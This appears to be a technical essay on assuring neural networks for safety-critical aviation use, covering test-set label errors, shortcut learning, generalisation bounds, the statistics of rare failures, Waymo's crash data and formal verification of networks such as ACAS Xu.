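Well-known test sets that researchers had used for years contained many wrong labels, even though a person can check a label by looking at the picture. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller examined ten data sets. For each one, they trained a model, flagged items for which it confidently predicted a different label, and asked people to check these. About half of the flagged labels were wrong. The paper estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and at least 6%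 in ImageNet's validation set, a standard test for image recognition.

A flawless network would score only 96.7% on a test set with 3.3% wrong labels. A team using that set could not show that its network meets a 99% requirement, and might choose a network that has learned to repeat the labellers' mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues found signs of this in mislabelled images, on which smaller networks often did better than larger ones once the labels had been corrected.

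Label errors matter more as networks improve. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan and colleagues examined every remaining mistake by a few of the best networks on a version of ImageNet that allows several correct labels per image. Nearly half of the supposed mistakes were actually correct answers, although about 40% were obviously wrong to human reviewers. A team that wants to demonstrate very low error rates therefore needs labels with even lower error rates.

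Cleanlab, which grew out of Northcutt's method, raised three false alarms in MLEAP, so people have to check what such tools flag. The tools are also weak against consistent errors. For example, the labelling instructions might place a runway's corner at the edge of the asphalt when the landing calculation needs the edge of the painted markings. All the labellers would then make the same error, and a network trained on their labels would reproduce it, leaving little disagreement for the tools to detect.

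### The hospital in the X-ray

A network can learn the wrong thing from a data set even when the labels are correct. Zech and colleagues showed this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018). They used about 158,000 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from each of the other two sources.

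They measured performance by the probability that a network gives a random image with pneumonia a higher score than a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on images from NIH and Mount Sinai reached 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking for pneumonia, gave 0.861. Networks could identify which of these two sources an image came from more than 99.9% of the time.

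This suggested that the network was partly recognising the hospital, and an experiment supported that explanation. Zech and colleagues selected training images so that pneumonia was either equally common at both sources or ten times as common at one of them. Training with the tenfold difference improved performance on new images from those two sources, but not on images from Indiana.

The problem was a correlation between the source of an image and its correct answer, which was useful at those two hospitals but misleading elsewhere. Cell counting would not have caught it, because both sources supplied plenty of images with and without pneumonia, so a check of every pair of hospital and diagnosis would have passed. A test of representativeness for those hospitals could also have passed, because the data reflected their real proportions.

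*The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research* (Hill, Koback and Schilling, 2024) shows how easily such shortcuts arise. The researchers trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The networks scored 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans on the same scale, by using image properties that happened to be related to the patients. Processing the images beforehand was not enough to remove these clues.

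A landing system could develop a similar fault if most pictures of wet runways came from one airport or one camera. The team can check for this by testing whether a simple model can predict the correct answer from the airport or camera alone. The team can also keep whole airports out of training, as Daedalean did with some runways, and then test the system at those airports to measure how much its performance falls on new data.

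### Synthetic images

A simulator can fill cells that are too rare or dangerous to photograph, and it can label the images automatically because the runway's position in each one is already known. The labels can still be wrong, as Dmitriev and colleagues found with their airport signs. EASA prefers a test set of real data, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for instance at or beyond the limits of normal flight. It makes an exception for networks that approximate an existing calculation. When a network replaces a large table, as in ACAS Xu, the table supplies the correct answers.

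Altering existing pictures is a simpler way to make more data. The MLEAP partners added 20 altered versions of each of the 28 lightning pictures, making 588 in total, and five of each dent picture. On the plots, the lightning data then filled their region much better, but the dent data moved away from their original pattern, which the partners read as a possible loss of representativeness. Even the improvement in the lightning data should be interpreted with care. The 588 pictures show no new lightning strikes, so any unusual kind of damage missing from the original 28 is still missing.

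Simulated images are good enough if the network behaves the same way on them as on real ones, regardless of how realistic they look to a person. One way to check is to photograph real approaches, recreate each in the simulator with the same position, weather and light, and run the network on both versions. If it misplaces the runway's corners by an average of 1.5 pixels in the simulated images and 4 in the real ones, the simulated score is too optimistic. The team should also compare the errors pair by pair, because the averages can be equal even when the network fails on different approaches in the two sets.

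A discriminator trained to tell real images from simulated ones offers another check, but it may distinguish them by camera noise that doesn't affect finding a runway. Both methods also need real images for comparison, and the team can't collect these in a storm too violent to fly in, which is where it needs the simulator most. The team can show that the simulator is realistic in light rain but has to assume that this holds in the storm.

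### Conditions nobody listed

All this work starts from an ODD written by people, so a data set can fill every cell and still lack a condition that nobody made into a parameter, such as smoke from a nearby field or a runway with fresh black repairs across its markings. Critics can fairly object that a completeness score measures the data only against the conditions the team thought of.

Conventional requirements have the same weakness. The requirements for the ground-proximity warning, for example, did not cover the case where the height sensor gives no reading. But a reviewer who later thinks of the missing case can read the code and work out what the program will do. With a network, the reviewer has to find or create suitable images and test the network on them.

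EASA's first answer is to have experts in both the aircraft system and the network review the parameters, their ranges and how they depend on one another. Galibert and colleagues also use the trained model as a source of information, alongside the ODD. The ODD guides data collection in advance, and the network's errors then show what is missing. If the network keeps failing on runways with black repairs, the team can add repairs to the ODD and collect more examples. This works only when the failures are visible. Zech's network did well on images from the two sources it had trained on, and its reliance on the hospital became clear only with data from a third.

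Sampling real flights at random also helps, because a random sample includes conditions whether or not anyone has listed them. If a condition occurs on 1% of approaches, a sample of 300 independent approaches has a 95% chance of including it:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

This is a good reason to require representativeness even when every cell is full. However, the same sample has only a 3% chance of including a condition that occurs on one approach in 10,000. An airline with 1,000 landings a day would meet that condition about every ten days, so the aircraft also needs a way to detect unfamiliar inputs in service.

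## How much do test results say about data the network has not seen?

Suppose a landing network misplaces the runway in 1% of its test images. Safety engineers need to know how often it will do so on approaches that nobody has photographed yet. If the test images are a fair sample of those approaches, a few thousand are enough to estimate the rate of common errors. But no test of practical length can estimate the rate of failures as rare as one in a billion hours.

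### The generalisation gap

In Issue 02, EASA defines the generalisation gap as the difference between two error rates. *E*in is the network's error on its training data, and *E*out is the error to expect in operation:

*G* = |*E*out − *E*in|

A network that is wrong on 0.5% of its training images and on 2% of images in service has a gap of 1.5 percentage points. A small gap does not by itself show that a network performs well, because a network that guesses at random does equally badly on both sets of images and has almost no gap.

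Nobody can measure *E*out before the system enters service, so objective LM-04 is to bound the gap. The gap must stay below one tolerance, *ε*, with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*, where *δ* is the second tolerance. The probability reflects chance in which data the team collects. If the team collected many training sets of the same size and trained on each, the bound would fail for at most a share *δ* of them.

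The classic bound goes back to work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in 1971. EASA prints it in this form, where *n* is the number of training examples and *d* is the VC dimension, named after them:

*G* < √( [*d* · log(2*n*/*d*) + log(1/*δ*)] / *n* )

The VC dimension measures how flexible a family of models is. It is the size of the largest set of examples for which the family can produce every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. A rule that warns below an adjustable height has a VC dimension of 1. It can be set to give either answer at any single height, but no setting makes it warn at 900 feet and stay silent at 400.

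For ReLU networks, the VC dimension grows at least roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so one million is a modest figure for a camera network. With ten million training examples and 95% confidence (*δ* = 0.05), the bound is

√( [1,000,000 × log 20 + 3] / 10,000,000 ) ≈ 0.55

Even if the network made no mistakes on its training images, this bound would allow it to be wrong on more than half of the new ones. With a billion training examples the bound falls to 0.09, and lowering it to 0.01 would take about 124 billion. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9999% has little effect by comparison, because it only changes the 3 in the numerator to 14. Textbook versions of the bound have slightly larger constants, which make them slightly looser.

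The bound is so loose because the weights depend on the training data. It therefore has to hold for every network that training might have produced, including one that memorised the examples and learned nothing else. Real networks usually do far better than this worst case, but the formula gives them the same bound as networks that don't.

### A bound from fresh images

A test set avoids this problem if the team fixes the network first and tests it afterwards. The network can no longer adapt to the images, so each one is like a toss of the same biased coin, and the team only has to estimate the bias. Hoeffding's inequality gives the margin of error for *n* independent test examples:

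*ε* = √( log(2/*δ*) / (2*n*) )

With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is ±1.4 percentage points. The formula does not include the number of weights, so the margin is the same for a network of any size. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples, and reducing it to ±0.1 points takes about 1.8 million.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any error rate, so the range it gives is wider than necessary when errors are few. If the network fails on 100 of the 10,000 images, an exact calculation puts its long-run error rate between about 0.8% and 1.2%.

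EASA suggests bounds of this kind for now, but notes that they require a large test set on top of the training set. MLEAP's lightning test set has only three pictures, which gives a Hoeffding margin of ±78 points. Under a further objective, LM-14, the developer checks the bound promised under LM-04 against the test set. A developer with a test set large enough for that check will usually learn more from the test score than from the bound. EASA also expects the bounds to be harder to provide for unsupervised learning, and partly for that reason limits such learning to low-criticality uses for now.

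### What newer theory achieves

Theorists still want bounds that use the training data alone, and the best ones no longer charge for every weight. One approach relies on compression. If a team can squeeze its trained network into a file of *K* bits, using a format chosen before seeing the data, the network is one of at most 2ᴷ possibilities. The simplest bound of this type is

*G* ≤ √( [*K* · log 2 + log(1/*δ*)] / (2*n*) )

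*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) presents the first useful results of this kind for networks of practical size. Researchers call a bound vacuous if it gives no information, for instance if it only guarantees an error below 100%. The paper considers a network that fits into 30 KiB and classifies 90% of its training images and 70% of its test images correctly. With ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, the simple formula gives a gap of at most 26 points, which would guarantee 64% accuracy, close to the 70% measured on test images. But the compression available at the time left files about ten times as large, for which the same formula guarantees only 8%. This is still better than guessing among ImageNet's thousand categories, though the paper describes its bounds as "far from tight".

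PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea. Before training, researchers choose a probability distribution over all possible weights, and the bound becomes looser the further training moves that distribution. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this method in 2017 to obtain a non-vacuous bound for a neural network. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) reports that a compression-based PAC-Bayes result from 2022 bounded the ImageNet error of MobileViT, a small image network, at 40.9%.

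These guarantees often apply to a modified version of the network rather than the one a team would install. Many PAC-Bayes bounds hold for a network that draws its weights at random, and compression bounds hold for the compressed version. For language models, *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) treats each training document as one example. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) argues that document-level bounds need compression so severe that the resulting models write poor text. It treats each token as an example instead, which supplies far more examples, and obtains bounds for models with 70 billion parameters. The 2025 paper derives bounds for trained networks without modifying them.

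This is considerable progress in explaining why large networks generalise at all. For certification, a test set still does better. ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would be enough to estimate a network's error to within 0.6 percentage points, provided the network had never used them.

### Independent samples, unchanged conditions, one use

The margin of ±1.4 points depends on assumptions that often do not hold in real projects. Hoeffding's inequality requires independent examples, but frames from the same landing are not independent.

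Suppose the 10,000 test images come from 50 landings with 200 frames each. The safe method is to calculate the error rate for each landing and treat the results as 50 independent numbers. The margin then grows to ±19 points, which is pessimistic if errors within a landing are only weakly correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, the frames carry about as much information as 478 independent images, and the margin is roughly ±6 points. In either case, the team gains more from another ten landings than from another 2,000 frames of the landings it already has.

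The calculation also assumes that operation resembles the test. Researchers call a difference between the two a distribution shift, and the previous section described how to look for one. If, for example, the network's test error is 1%, and 5% of real approaches take place in conditions that the test set lacks, the error in service could be anything from 0.95% to 5.95%. A larger test set of the same kind does not narrow that range.

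The formula applies to one network and one use of the test set. A team that compares *k* networks on the same images has to replace log(2/*δ*) with log(2*k*/*δ*). For fifty networks and 10,000 images, the margin rises from 1.4 points to nearly 2. The increase is small, and Cima and colleagues accept such comparisons if the team controls them carefully. But the correction works only if the team chose all fifty networks before seeing any scores, so it does not cover the kind of rework that Dmitriev and colleagues did on their sign detector.

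### Repeating the ImageNet test

Researchers had compared networks on the same public test sets for years, so the published scores may have been too high. To check this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, following the original procedure as closely as they could. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) reports that accuracy fell by 4 to 10% for a broad range of networks. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), by the same researchers, reports drops of 11 to 14% on ImageNet.

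Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder, and that the scores depended on small details of how people had selected and cleaned the pictures. Repeated use of the old test sets was probably not the cause. If designers had tuned their networks to the old images, the newest networks should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost the least. Each point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one.

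Logan Engstrom and colleagues found one of those details in 2020. To match the difficulty of the old images, the replication team had asked several people whether each picture fitted its label, then chosen pictures with similar levels of agreement. With only a few answers per picture, some pictures scored high by luck, so the new set was harder than it appeared. Correcting for this explained all but about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy.

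That explanation makes the networks look somewhat better, but it does little to help a developer who has to meet a 95% requirement. Careful people tried to reproduce a test set from its written procedure, and a selection effect they had not noticed changed the score by several percentage points. Hoeffding's margin for a test set of that size, 10,000 images, would have been 1.4 points.

The ranking of the networks changed less than their scores did. In 2021, John Miller and colleagues compared many models on original and shifted test sets and found that accuracy on one usually had a nearly linear relationship with accuracy on the other. The relationship was much weaker for some shifts, such as tissue images from different hospitals. A team can therefore often use a test to pick the better of two networks, but not to predict how well it will perform on different data.

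### Equal scores, different networks

Even a reliable ranking cannot separate networks with the same score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained groups of networks that differed only in the random seed, which determines such things as the starting weights. Fifty copies of a standard image network had nearly identical accuracy on ordinary ImageNet test images, but their scores varied much more on pixelated or low-contrast versions. The researchers found a similar pattern in networks that detect eye disease when they tested them on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data.

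They call such a training process underspecified, because the data and the test score do not determine which of many different networks it will produce. The two-unit network whose answer for −3 depended on a starting weight is a small example.

This weakens the common check of training a network several times and comparing the scores. Daedalean did this with its landing network and confirmed that the versions scored about equally, but fifty networks can have similar scores and still react differently to an unfamiliar camera. In objective LM-11, EASA asks for an analysis of the learning algorithm's stability and names random starting weights as one possible source of instability. A developer would learn more from that analysis by running the retrained versions on stress tests, such as blurred images or a runway new to all of them. If their outputs differed widely, it would mean that the approved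 network's behaviour in those conditions is partly due to chance.

### Failures too rare to test for

So far the errors have been common enough to count. Safety requirements often concern failures that should never appear in a test at all, and a simple calculation gives the evidence from a perfect record. If a system fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is

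(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ᵖⁿ

If a network fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. After *n* trials without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that *p* is below 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4.7/*p* trials instead of 3/*p* to show with the same confidence that the failure probability is below *p*.

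A landing network that classifies all 10,000 independent test images correctly has thus shown an error rate below 0.03% per image. At ten images a second, it processes 36,000 an hour, so up to 11 errors an hour would be consistent with that result. Ordinary software can filter out an isolated error, but errors caused by glare or haze tend to affect several images in a row.

The next table applies the rule to the tolerable rates for aircraft failure conditions. The last column is for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year.

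| Rate to demonstrate, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One system running day and night | Fleet of 1,000 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ (minor) | 3,000 | 4 months | 9 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ (major) | 300,000 | 34 years | 5 weeks |
| 10⁻⁷ (hazardous) | 30 million | 3,420 years | 10 years |
| 10⁻⁹ (catastrophic) | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 1,000 years |

This problem predates neural networks in aviation. Butler and Finelli did a related calculation at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). For a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour, a tester would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

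They also considered whether a team could take a shortcut by fixing faults as it finds them and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability fell from 0.98 per input to less than 0.001 as programmers removed six faults. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target once they had removed 23, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing.

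Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that later fixes improve a program less, because testing finds the faults that often cause failures early, and the remaining faults rarely cause them. In their data from a command and control system, the mean time to failure rose 3.6-fold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. They also cite large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years.

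Littlewood and Strigini argue that a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ is a meaningful number for software, using a fleet calculation much like Rushby's. Even at that rate, one system has about a one in ten chance of failing somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft within 30 years.

Faster computers have since shortened the time such a test would take. A team with 10,000 computers, each simulating flight at a thousand times real speed, could complete three billion hours in under two weeks. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) review their argument after twenty years. They accept that simulation has made very long tests feasible, but point out that doubts about the test equipment then limit how much confidence the results can give. Suppose the team is 99% sure that its simulator reproduces everything that matters. If there is a 1% chance that a fault with a rate of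 10⁻⁴ per hour went undetected because of the simulator, that chance alone adds 10⁻⁶ to the expected rate, a thousand times the target. Being 99% sure would be hard to justify for a camera network, because its inputs are pictures of the whole outside world.

Littlewood and Strigini also object to two uses of their work. Some engineers quote it as proof that no claim better than 10⁻⁴ is ever possible, although the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its developer can do. Others use it to defend standards that accept good practice in place of a number. Littlewood and Strigini think an authority that lacks the evidence should refuse the system, admit openly that its confidence is limited, or set a weaker target at first and treat this as a political decision about risk. This choice is harder to avoid with a neural network, because reviewers can learn little from the design beyond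 what the tests show.

### Evidence from driverless cars

Road vehicles are the best test of what large amounts of operation can show, because people crash often enough for their crash rate to be measured and used as a standard. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND, applied the rule of three to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

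Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has now driven almost that distance. It counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in five American urban areas. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
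| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo did these calculations itself, but it used crash reports required by law and publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculations. It adjusts the comparison in several ways, such as raising the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes and weighting the human rates towards the districts where its cars drive most. The cities have hardly any snow, so the figures don't show how the cars would perform in it.

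The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, independently examined crashes over a shorter period, from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the overall rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The difference ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. San Francisco had 35% fewer. The researchers had to judge from written reports which crashes were serious enough to count. They could not calculate a rate for any other company, because only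 Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

The two analyses agree well enough to make a strong case that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the same kinds of street. But Waymo states that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over 271 million miles. RAND's 275 million miles would be enough only for a fleet with no deaths, and with one death the figure rises to about 435 million.

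Waymo's mileage is far too small to demonstrate aviation's target. At an average of 30 miles per hour, it amounts to about nine million hours. Even a perfect record over that time would support a failure rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, more than 300 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure condition. The record also covers the complete vehicle, its sensors and the remote staff who advise it in unusual situations, so it does not show how often any one network fails.

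### When the software changes

Waymo's total combines many versions of its software. The company says this is normal in vehicle-safety research, where analysts often group several manufacturers' emergency braking systems to measure the technology's overall effect. Combining versions is a fair way to measure how Waymo's cars have affected crash rates so far, but it does not establish whether next month's version is safe. Waymo assesses that before release with its own tests and a safety case.

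Evidence about an old version applies to a new one only as far as there is reason to believe that the change did no harm. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse the program may become. They see no way to gain high confidence in a repair except to run the software for a long time without a failure caused by that repair. In ordinary software, a reviewer can see which lines have changed and which parts of the program use them, but retraining a network can change all its weights at once. EASA does not currently accept systems that keep learning in operation, so on an aircraft the evidence at least refers to a fixed version.

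Frequent software updates leave little time to collect evidence about each version. Suppose a fleet drives four million miles a week and receives new software every six weeks, so that each version covers 24 million miles. At Waymo's benchmark rate, human drivers would have about five crashes with serious injuries over that distance, so a version that had none would probably be safer than human drivers. But human drivers would cause only about a quarter of a death on average over the same distance, so even a crash-free record would be almost no evidence about the version's rate of fatal crashes.

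A developer can recover some of the lost evidence by running the old and new networks on the same recorded inputs. Suppose they give equally good results on 9,960 of 10,000 independent images, while the update corrects 25 old errors and introduces 15 new ones. The error rate has fallen by 0.1 percentage points, with a margin of only about ±0.12 points because the images on which the networks do equally well cancel out of the comparison. That range still includes zero, so the improvement may be due to chance. The 15 new errors deserve closer attention than the average change, because if most of them show runways in snow, the update has probably made winter landings more dangerous.

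## Can a network's behaviour be proved instead of tested?

A test shows what a network does with one input, and no number of tests covers all the inputs in between. Formal verification uses mathematics to cover a whole region of inputs at once. The engineer states a property, which consists of a region *X* of possible inputs and a set *Y* of permitted outputs:

for every *x* in *X*, *f*(*x*) is in *Y*

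A program called a verifier then searches for a proof or a counterexample, an input in *X* whose output lies outside *Y*. It may run out of time before finding either. A proof holds for every input in the region, however rare, whereas a statistical bound applies only to the average failure rate. Aviation already has rules for using such proofs on ordinary software, in DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C.

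### Bounding the two-unit network

The two-unit network that computes |*x*| is small enough to verify by hand. Its output is ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). Suppose *x* lies between −1 and 2, and the output must never exceed 2.5.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, tracks the smallest and largest value that each unit can produce:

- The first unit's sum is *x*, which lies between −1 and 2, so its output lies between 0 and 2.
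- The second unit's sum is −*x*, which lies between −2 and 1, so its output lies between 0 and 1.
- The network adds the two outputs, so the result lies between 0 and 3.

The true range is 0 to 2. An output of 3 would require *x* to be 2 for the first unit and −1 for the second, but interval arithmetic treats the units' inputs as independent even though they are the same. The bound is correct but too loose to prove that the output stays within the limit of 2.5.

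Splitting the input range at zero solves the problem. Between −1 and 0, the first unit outputs 0 and the second at most 1. Between 0 and 2, the second unit outputs 0 and the first at most 2. Together the two cases give the exact output range, 0 to 2, which proves the requirement.

This method is called branch and bound. The verifier calculates bounds for each case, drops the cases that already meet the requirement and splits the rest again. In large networks it often splits on a unit instead of an input, treating positive and negative sums as separate cases. Within each case, that unit's ReLU is a straight line.

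Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits. Many leading verifiers use linear bound propagation, which bounds each unit by straight lines instead of fixed numbers. Between −1 and 2, ReLU(*x*) never rises above the line 2(*x* + 1)/3, which joins its values at the two ends. In the same way, ReLU(−*x*) never rises above (2 − *x*)/3. The output therefore never exceeds

2(*x* + 1)/3 + (2 − *x*)/3 = (*x* + 4)/3

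This is at most 2, which is the exact upper bound. The lines give it without a split because they are written in terms of the shared input. In a network with many layers, the gaps between the lines and the true values add up, so the verifier usually has to split anyway.

Even a network this small is easy to misread. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) use it as their example in *Reluplex* and state that its output always equals its input, but the equations they print compute |*x*|. Their worked calculation uses only inputs between 0 and 1, where |*x*| equals *x*.

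### Why some proofs take too long

Each ReLU unit can double the number of cases a proof must cover. Katz and colleagues showed that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so it is unlikely that any method can avoid this growth for every network.

Their argument turns a famous hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "not *c*" is 1 − *c*, and a single ReLU unit can evaluate the clause:

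1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b* − (1 − *c*))

The result is 1 if at least one of the three parts is true and 0 otherwise. A network that adds up the results for *n* clauses can output *n* only if some choice makes all of them true. The construction must also exclude inputs between 0 and 1, for example by requiring *x* − ReLU(2*x* − 1) to be zero for each input *x*, which happens only at 0 and 1. A verifier that always worked quickly would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, along with thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast general method.

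NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Many networks engineers want to verify are much easier than that, and the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu became the standard example.

### Collision avoidance with ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu gives a drone one of five instructions: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. Its developers calculated scores for these instructions in a huge number of situations and stored them in a table. The raw results take up hundreds of gigabytes, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026). Even a version about 180 times smaller exceeds two gigabytes, while a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory.

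Researchers therefore trained 45 networks to approximate the table. Together, the networks need less than three megabytes. The system chooses a network based on the previous instruction and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. That network uses the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds to score each possible instruction, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers and about 13,000 weights.

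Developers had tested the earlier system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network also produces outputs for inputs between the tested points. Katz and colleagues wrote Reluplex to check those outputs too. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities. Reluplex treats the values before and after each ReLU as separate variables, allows them to violate the ReLU function temporarily, and repairs the violations one at a time. It splits a unit into two cases only after repairing it five times. Earlier verifiers had handled networks with only 10 to 20 hidden units.

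These were the results for the ten main properties in 2017:

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proofs, 4 timeouts | 110 hours for the proofs |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proof, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours |
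| Other aircraft directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 for each | All proved | 11 hours |
| Other aircraft near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proof | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timeout | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |
| Three further properties, each for a particular region | 1 for each | All proved | 83 hours |

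On average, each of the 41 proofs in the top row took 2.7 hours and about 37,000 splits, a tiny fraction of the possible cases.

Katz and colleagues decided that the 35 counterexamples to the second property were acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous instruction, so "clear of conflict" can score worst even when the other aircraft is far away. Accepting the counterexamples may be reasonable, but it means the property was wrong. A developer who changes a requirement after seeing it fail should have to justify the change to someone independent. The counterexample after "weak left" was a real fault. It confirmed a discrepancy with the table that had also appeared in simulations, and the plan was to retrain the network.

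Verifiers have become much faster since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 186 combinations of these properties and networks, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. Three tools solved all of them, including the five on which Reluplex had timed out. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47. Part of the gain comes from better hardware, since all three tools ran on graphics processors.

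Ten properties do not establish that the networks match the table everywhere. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier project that came closer by dividing part of the input space into 304,000 boxes. In each box, a verifier checked whether every instruction the network could give was consistent with the table. The project covered only one value of the time to lost separation and fixed speeds for both aircraft. For two simplified open-source systems, Christensen and colleagues instead compare the networks with the table at every grid point and keep the table's answer wherever a network is wrong. This check does not cover the points in between, where real aircraft nearly always are. A simple system can avoid this gap by rounding its inputs to the grid before the network receives them.

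### What verifiers could do in 2026

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 regular benchmarks, each a set of related problems. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks. The smallest networks had about 100 weights and the largest 138 million.

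The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

The 94% overstates how well verification works for large networks. Almost a third of the problems come from one benchmark on classifying sentences, with networks of about 4,000 weights and 30 inputs. A deliberately simple tool, entered as a baseline, solved 46% of all problems. The network with 138 million weights appears in only 18 problems, some of which let just one pixel change. Results for individual benchmarks are more informative:

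| Benchmark | Weights per network | What can vary | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Distance, angles and speeds | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | Sensor readings | 62 of 62 |
| Generated pictures of a vehicle | 500,000 to 68 million | Distance and four settings for the surroundings | 20 of 21 |
| Photographs in 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Every pixel, slightly | 160 of 200 |

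How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. One benchmark includes networks that its designers rewrote to compute exactly the same function in a form that is harder to verify.

Developers can also make verification easier through training, but they lose accuracy. In another benchmark, the best tool solved 38 of 60 problems on networks trained for provable robustness. Two of these networks classify small pictures from the CIFAR-10 dataset and were trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 of the brightness range in every pixel. They classify only about 57% of ordinary test pictures correctly, whereas good conventional networks exceed 95%, and their answers are both correct and provably robust for only about 35% of the pictures. Networks trained for changes of up to 2/255 reach about 84% accuracy, with a provable share between 60% and 66%. Developers can't yet combine proofs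 of this kind with the high accuracy that some camera networks need.

Durand and colleagues wrote in 2023 that formal verifiers were slow and limited to small ReLU networks of a simple design. The 2026 benchmarks include convolutional networks and small transformers, so the limit on design no longer holds. The competition's new format for properties also lets one property cover several networks. A developer could use it to prove a limit on how much an updated network's output can differ from the old one's across a whole region of inputs, instead of comparing the two only on recorded inputs.

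### ForMuLA and other industrial trials

EASA and Collins Aerospace, an American maker of aircraft equipment, studied how such proofs could fit into learning assurance. They published the report of their project, Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA), in April 2023. Their test case was a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last, so that maintenance staff on the ground can plan its replacement.

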